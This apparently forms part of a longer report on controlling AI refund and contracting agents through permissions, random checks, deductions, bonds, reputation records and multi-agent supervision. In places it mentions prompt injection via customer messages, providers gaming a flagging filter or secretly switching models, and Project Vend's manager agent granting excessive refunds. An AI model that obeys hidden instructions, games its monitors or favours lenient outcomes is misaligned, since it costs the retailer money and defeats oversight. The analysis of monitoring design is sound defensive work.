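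A full reset after every update would discard useful information about the provider, because its care in testing and its honesty about mistakes probably carry over from one version to the next. It would also let the provider erase a bad record by releasing an update. The retailer can solve both problems by keeping one record for the software and another for the provider.

| Event | Software's record | Company's record |
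|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | Keep a small part | Keep |
| The provider renames the product | Keep | Keep |
| The provider reports a serious error promptly | Count the error | Lower it slightly |
| The provider hides a serious error | Count the error | Lower it sharply |
| Another company buys the product | Keep | Use the new owner's record |

The software's record predicts how the AI agent will decide the next claim, while the company's record gives the provider something to lose, as long as the provider can't abandon that record. The retailer should therefore attach the company's record to a registered company and the people who own it, rather than to an account or a product name. On ERC-8004, however, the owner of an AI agent's identity can transfer it to someone else. Liu counted 1,961 transfers in roughly the first two weeks. Many of these may have been platforms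 handing identities to their users, but a buyer could use the same mechanism to acquire a good reputation it hadn't earned.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) consider a provider that earns a high reputation with one model and then secretly switches to another. They propose tying an AI agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, a profile of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a responsible human. A contract can already name the responsible party. The technical parts are less certain, because a fingerprint identifies a model but doesn't prove that the provider is running it. Comparing behaviour could reveal a big change but might miss a small one, as TokenRhythm's test did with a previous release of the same model.

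### Copies and rare cases

Many copies of an AI agent can share one name, which helps with prediction. If 50 retailers each use the same refund agent for 10,000 claims a month and pool their records, they collect 30,000 cases in about two days. They could then obtain a bound of 1 in 10,000 soon after every update.

But the copies may have different instructions, tools and permissions. A clean record from bookshops doesn't show that the agent can handle claims for broken furniture. The provider could also run its best model for the retailers whose ratings attract the most attention and a cheaper one for the rest.

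Shared flaws are a problem for the rule of three, as they are for insurers, because the rule assumes that failures are independent. Suppose the agent pays any claim that contains a particular sentence, and no fraudster has discovered this yet. The 50 retailers could collect a million clean cases and then all lose money on the same afternoon once a fraudster finds the flaw. A long record is therefore much weaker evidence about weaknesses that someone may deliberately look for than about random accidents, for which it is good evidence.

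The record is weakest for rare, large claims. Suppose only ten of the retailer's 30,000 clean cases were claims above $1,000, on which the AI agent made a recommendation and an employee decided. The failure rate on such claims could still be as high as 26%. A dishonest provider might also behave well on small claims and wait to cheat on a large one.

The retailer should therefore keep a separate score for large claims, and not let a good record on $60 refunds raise the agent's limit to $1,000. At ten large claims every three months, it would take seven and a half years to collect the 300 clean cases needed to lower the bound to 1%. The provider will almost certainly have replaced the model by then, so an employee will have to keep approving these claims.

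## Combining the remedies in one deployment

A trust score can't cover the largest claims, and every other remedy has gaps too, so a retailer will usually need several at once. The order in which it chooses them matters because some later choices depend on figures from earlier ones.

### The order of decisions

The retailer should start by limiting what the AI agent may do, since a limit works before anyone knows how good the agent is. In Su's simulation, cutting permissions changed the results far more than changing pay did. A limit of $100 a claim isn't enough by itself, because a fraudster who discovered a sentence that got every claim paid could submit 5,000 claims in an afternoon and collect $500,000. Ordinary customers claim about $20,000 a day in total, at $60 each, so a total limit of $25,000 a day would stop the fraud early and rarely delay an honest customer.

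The next step is to look at the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven task characteristics, including complexity, duration and the amount of private information involved. The most useful for choosing remedies are verifiability, which is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result, and reversibility, which is how far anyone can undo the effects. A principal can delegate easily verified work to an agent it barely trusts, but work that is hard to verify calls for a trusted agent or expensive supervision. If nobody can undo the effects, as with a financial trade or a deleted database, Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on authority and liability.

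Refunds are fairly easy to check and reverse. An employee can judge a claim in about eight minutes, and the retailer can make payments reversible by holding them for a day. Suppose the retailer also wants an AI agent to negotiate a three-year contract with a courier. Even after three years, nobody can be sure that another courier would have been better, and signing the contract would commit the retailer for the whole period.

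| Decision | Refund desk | Courier contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit what the AI agent may do | It may pay $100 a claim and $25,000 a day | It may collect quotes and draft terms, but not sign |
| 2. Judge whether people can verify and undo the work | Yes, for $4 a claim and with a day's delay | Mostly no |
| 3. Choose the checks | Flagged claims and a random sample | A person reads every draft |
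| 4. Write the payment contract | Deductions for verified errors | A flat fee |
| 5. Set the bond and insurance | A bond for the security reviews; insurance against leaks | A bond only for duties an outsider can check, such as declaring payments from couriers |
| 6. Read the certificate | A test on old claims is informative | Few old contracts have a known right answer |
| 7. Widen permissions as the record grows | Possible within months | One contract every three years is too few |

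The deduction comes after the checks because its size depends on how many errors the checks find. The bond then covers duties that a deduction from the fee can't enforce. The retailer reads the certificate late in the process because it can't tell whether the assessor tested the right tools and permissions until it has decided which ones to allow. It can make the first six decisions on paper before it signs anything.

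For tasks like the courier contract, Tomašev and colleagues suggest delegating a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise splitting it into smaller pieces until someone can. For example, the AI agent could collect ten quotes, which an employee can compare with the couriers' own emails. It could also work out what each courier would have charged for last year's parcels, which an employee can check with a spreadsheet. A person would then choose the courier and sign the contract.

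This makes the work safer, but the result can still be poor even if every piece is correct. An employee who confirms all ten quotes still won't notice that the AI agent never contacted the cheapest courier. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but have not tested it.

They would also withdraw permissions automatically if an agent's score suddenly fell. The retailer could cut the refund limit if 200 random checks found more than ten errors, which would almost never happen at the usual error rate. Raising the limit again should take longer than cutting it, since a mistaken cut only gives employees some extra work.

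### What the combination costs

The refund desk receives 10,000 requests a month. The better model gets 2% of them wrong and the cheaper one 5%, and each wrong decision costs the retailer $60. A filter flags 500 decisions, which include half of the errors. Employees check all of these and 1,000 others chosen at random, and each check costs $4. For simplicity, this example assumes that they find every error in the decisions they check and correct it in time.

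The provider also posts a $12,000 bond, which it loses if it skips a monthly security review. The bond earns no interest while it is held, so at a 10% annual cost of capital it costs the provider $100 a month, which the provider adds to its fee.

| Monthly cost | All remedies, better model | No checks, better model | No checks, cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking flagged decisions | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
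| Checking random decisions | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Errors that remain | about $5,400 | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| Bond | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | about $11,500 | $12,000 | $30,000 |

The deductions don't appear in the table because an honest provider's fee rises by the same amount, about $2,000 a month.

The combination saves about $18,500 a month if an unwatched provider would have used the cheaper model, but only about $500 if it would have used the better one anyway. Nearly all the benefit comes from keeping the provider from using the cheaper model. A retailer certain that its provider is honest would do better to check only the flagged decisions, at a total cost of $8,000.

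The table leaves out leaks of customer records. On the earlier figures, the expected loss from leaks is about $800 a month if the provider does the reviews and $5,000 if it doesn't, so the bond is worth far more than the $100 it costs. The auditor who looks for skipped reviews would also charge a fee, but the bond would be worthwhile even if that fee were several thousand dollars a month.

### Which remedies replace one another

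With random checks alone, the provider had to lose $100 for each error found before switching to the cheaper model became unprofitable. The filter makes a much smaller deduction possible. If it also catches half of the 300 extra errors from the cheaper model, employees find 150 of them among the flagged decisions and about 16 in the random sample. The deduction then has to exceed only

$3,000 / 166 ≈ $18.

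An honest provider still loses about $2,000 a month on average, because employees find more of its errors too. But the monthly total would typically vary by about $190, compared with more than $400 under the $100 deduction, because the sum of many small deductions varies less than the sum of a few large ones. A provider that dislikes risk should therefore accept a lower fee.

Checks and penalties can replace each other only up to a point, because by Becker's rule there is no threat if either is zero. The same applies to the bond. If an auditor notices skipped reviews half of the time instead of a quarter, the retailer can halve the bond, but if nobody audits the provider, a bond of any size won't deter it from skipping reviews.

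Using the filter to replace random checks would lower costs but could leave errors undetected. If employees checked only 200 random decisions, the deduction would rise from $18 to about $20, and the total monthly cost would fall from about $11,500 to $8,800. But the provider may work out which claims the filter flags. It could then use the better model for those 500 claims and the cheaper one for everything else, which would save it $2,850 a month and cause 150 extra errors that only random checks can find.

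With 1,000 random checks, employees would find about 16 of these errors, and the deduction would have to be about $180. With 200 checks, they would find about three, and the deduction would have to be about $900. The retailer could instead deduct slightly more than $190 for each error in a random sample of 1,000 and nothing for errors in flagged decisions. That would deter both kinds of switching. An honest provider would still lose about $2,000 a month on average, but the amount would vary more.

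The retailer also uses the results of random checks to decide when to widen the AI agent's permissions. If it wants 500 checked decisions before raising the refund limit, it needs about two weeks at 1,000 checks a month, or two and a half months at 200. A good record can justify fewer checks later, but a retailer that stops checking will have no record of how the agent performs after an update. Checking ordinary claims also keeps employees in practice. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people who handle only unusual cases will gradually lose the skill to judge them, and suggest occasionally giving people work that an AI agent could have done.

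Some remedies work against each other, as full insurance and the security reviews can. Deductions give the provider a reason to alter the log, so the retailer should have its own copy before the first deduction. A certificate can reduce the number of checks in the first month, but if employees never check a certified product, nobody will notice when the certificate stops being accurate.

### When checking gets more expensive

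All of this depends on employees being able to judge a refund for $4. If a check costs c dollars and everything else stays the same, the monthly cost of the combination is

1,500 × c + $5,500.

At about $4.35 a check, the arrangement costs the retailer $12,000 in total, the same as an honest provider with no checks. Above that price, it is worthwhile only as protection against a dishonest provider. At $10 a check, it costs about $20,500 and is worthwhile only if there is at least a 47% chance that an unwatched provider would switch models. At about $16.35 a check, it costs $30,000, as much as the retailer would bear if an unwatched provider did switch models.

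At the same hourly wage, a $16.35 check takes about 33 minutes. A furniture shop could easily need that long to decide whether a customer or the courier broke a table. Checking flagged decisions stops paying for itself at $12 a check, so the shop should first look for cheaper evidence, such as photographs taken at delivery. If it can't find any, it should let the AI agent settle only the simple claims rather than keep the whole arrangement at a loss.

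For very small tasks, negotiating, writing contracts and verifying results can cost more than the task is worth, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. A shop with 20 refund requests a month can pay an employee $80 to decide them all, which is probably less than the cost of reading the provider's contract.

### AI agents that employ other AI agents

The refund desk already has a short chain of AI agents, in which one summarises the customer's message and another decides the claim. Rauba and colleagues argue that designers should treat such systems as principal-agent problems. A supervising AI agent acts as the principal. It divides up the task, hands out the pieces and combines the answers, but each agent below it has read material that the supervisor has not.

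A human supervisor wouldn't have time to read everything. An AI supervisor might have time, but the material may not fit in its context window, and models tend to lose track of details in long texts. If the supervisor did read everything, there would be little point in delegating.

Rauba and colleagues want to apply mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties produce a desired result. Such rules can restrict, reward or penalise the parties' actions. One objection is that AI agents may not pursue their interests rationally. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train AI agents to optimise objectives, so the assumption of rationality may fit them better than it fits people.

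That may be true of rewards in training, but a bonus that one AI agent promises another is only text in a prompt. If one provider owns both agents, the bonus doesn't change who has the money. Restrictions don't have this weakness, so they are the more promising half of the proposal. The paper argues for a research programme and contains no experiments of its own.

### How errors add up

Even AI agents with no conflicting aims can lose information between them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers several agents whose errors are independent and any one of which can spoil the result. Suppose one AI agent reads the refund request, a second finds the records and a third decides, and each makes a mistake in 2% of cases. The chance that at least one of them does is

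1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%,

which would cost the retailer about $35,000 a month instead of $12,000. If a central AI agent sees the intermediate work and catches half of the mistakes, the error rate falls to about 3% and the cost to about $18,000. It would have to catch about two-thirds of them to do as well as a single agent with a 2% error rate. A chain is worth having only if dividing the work makes each agent much more accurate, or brings some other benefit such as speed.

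*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single AI agents with several kinds of team. *SPD-RAG* (2026) reports that, in this comparison, a central coordinator improved results by 80.9% on tasks that agents could do in parallel. It also reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when they had a coordinator.

It is unclear what these factors measure, because the original study defines one measure for error rates and another for the extra computing that coordination failures cause, and *SPD-RAG* doesn't specify which it is quoting. An error rate can't rise 17-fold unless it starts below 6%. The comparison still favours having a coordinator, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly advises starting with one central supervisor, measuring where it falls short, and adding complexity only when necessary. The computer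 scientist James Zou, quoted in Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, says that in many settings current AI agents don't work very well as a team.

### An AI manager that liked refunds

A supervisor can share the failings of the AI agents it supervises. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent ran small shops in the company's offices, and Anthropic added a second agent to manage it, partly to stop it from giving away so much. The agent then gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the whole sale. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

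The shopkeeper and manager agents ran on the same underlying model. When a customer proposed buying onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to agree until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic thinks the manager may have done more harm than good. It got better results by making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before answering a customer, and by putting a separate AI agent in charge of custom clothing.

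An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the project's losses at over $1,000. Developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones. Many of the customers were deliberately trying to fool the shop, but some of the refund desk's customers will try to fool it too. A retailer that tells an AI supervisor to reduce one kind of loss should also watch the others.

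### Team size and pay

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, works out how many AI agents a principal should employ and how much it should pay them. The principal sees only a noisy measure of the team's output, and the noise grows faster than the team. If the variance of the noise is proportional to the team's size raised to the power γ, the best bonus for each unit of measured output is

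q × (γ − 1) / γ,

where q is what the unit is worth to the principal. With γ = 2, the bonus is half of q however noisy the measure is. The principal responds to extra noise by employing fewer agents instead. If the variance becomes four times as large, the best team is half the size. With other patterns of noise the bonus does change, but by less than it would if the size of the team were fixed.

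The principal can also use an AI supervisor to make the measure more precise, which allows a larger team. With γ = 2, the supervisor is worth its cost only if the optimal team size more than doubles. Ray also finds that good supervisors are worth more when they supervise good agents, so a principal should put its best supervisor in charge of its best team.

The model assumes that AI agents want pay and dislike risk. Ray suggests that a badly paid agent might use up its budget and have to shut down, which would give it a reason to avoid risk. If agents don't mind risk, the model sets no limit on the size of the team. The model also has no field data behind it, and it may describe a retailer that hires several outside companies better than one that runs several AI agents. A retailer that can't measure its agents well still has a practical reason to use fewer of them, because an employee who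 finds an error has to work out which agent caused it.

### Authority and responsibility along the chain

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that no AI agent pass on more authority than it received, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) has the same rule. Tomašev and colleagues go further and would pass on only the authority that the delegated task requires. The agent that summarises messages needs to read one message at a time and doesn't need to make payments. If it has only the permissions it needs, a fraudster who hides an instruction in a message can't get it to pay him. This limits the loss, but he might still get it to write a misleading summary, and the deciding agent could then pay up to $100.

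For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest signed reports. The provider would monitor a supplier's AI agent and sign a report on its work, and the retailer would check how well the provider monitors. In the lamp case, such a report might have recorded a finished summary with a good quality score, even though the summary left out the customer's most important sentence. Passing along the original message with the summary would have been more useful, because the deciding agent could have read both. Both agents should also log their work under the same case number.

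A company can be liable for a supplier's mistake and recover only part of what it pays. Suppose the agent that summarises messages belongs to a supplier, which charges the provider one cent a message and limits its liability to twelve months of fees, or $1,200. If a faulty update causes 300 wrong refusals, the retailer loses $18,000. The retailer has no contract with the supplier, so it has to claim from the provider. The provider can then recover only $1,200 from the supplier, and several such claims could bankrupt a small provider.

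Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for this problem. At set points in the chain, an AI agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further along or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. In practice, a company would have to accept the liability. The retailer can get much the same result by making the provider as liable for its suppliers' work as for its own, and by having the agent stop for approval on large claims. The employee who reviews those claims needs enough time and information to refuse them. Otherwise, Tomašev and colleagues warn, the employee is there mainly to take the blame.

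### Warning signs

The remedies tend to fail gradually, and the usual reports may look good while this happens. Each sign below also has innocent explanations, so the retailer should investigate before accusing anyone.

| Remedy | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Employees approve every request to exceed a limit | Include some requests they should refuse, and see whether they do |
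| Monitoring | Employees find fewer errors in flagged decisions but no fewer in random ones | Repair the filter and check more decisions at random until it improves |
| Monitoring | Reviewers spot fewer than one planted error in three | Give them fewer cases or better evidence; at that rate the checks lose money |
| Incentives | Resolved cases rise, and so do successful disputes | Cancel the charge for those cases and check conversations that customers abandoned |
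| Incentives | Errors rise only in decisions the filter doesn't flag | Change the filter and base deductions on the random sample |
| Incentives in training | Customer satisfaction rises while refusals of known false claims fall | Lower the refund limit and have the provider train the model on correct decisions |
| Bonding | Reviews become more expensive, or the auditor inspects less often | Recalculate the bond; it must exceed the saving divided by the chance of discovery |
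| Insurance | The insurer stops asking about security reviews, or excludes AI at renewal | Have an auditor check the reviews and get the terms of any cover in writing |
| Signalling | The certified error rate is under 2%, but random checks find 4% | Treat the certificate as expired and test the current version on recent claims |
| Reputation | A good record consists mostly of small, easy claims | Score large and difficult claims separately |
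| Reputation | The provider plans to close or sell its service | Check more decisions and keep the bond until problems have had time to appear |
| Supervision by another AI agent | The two agents agree even on decisions that customers later overturn | Have a person read the original messages and records in a random sample |
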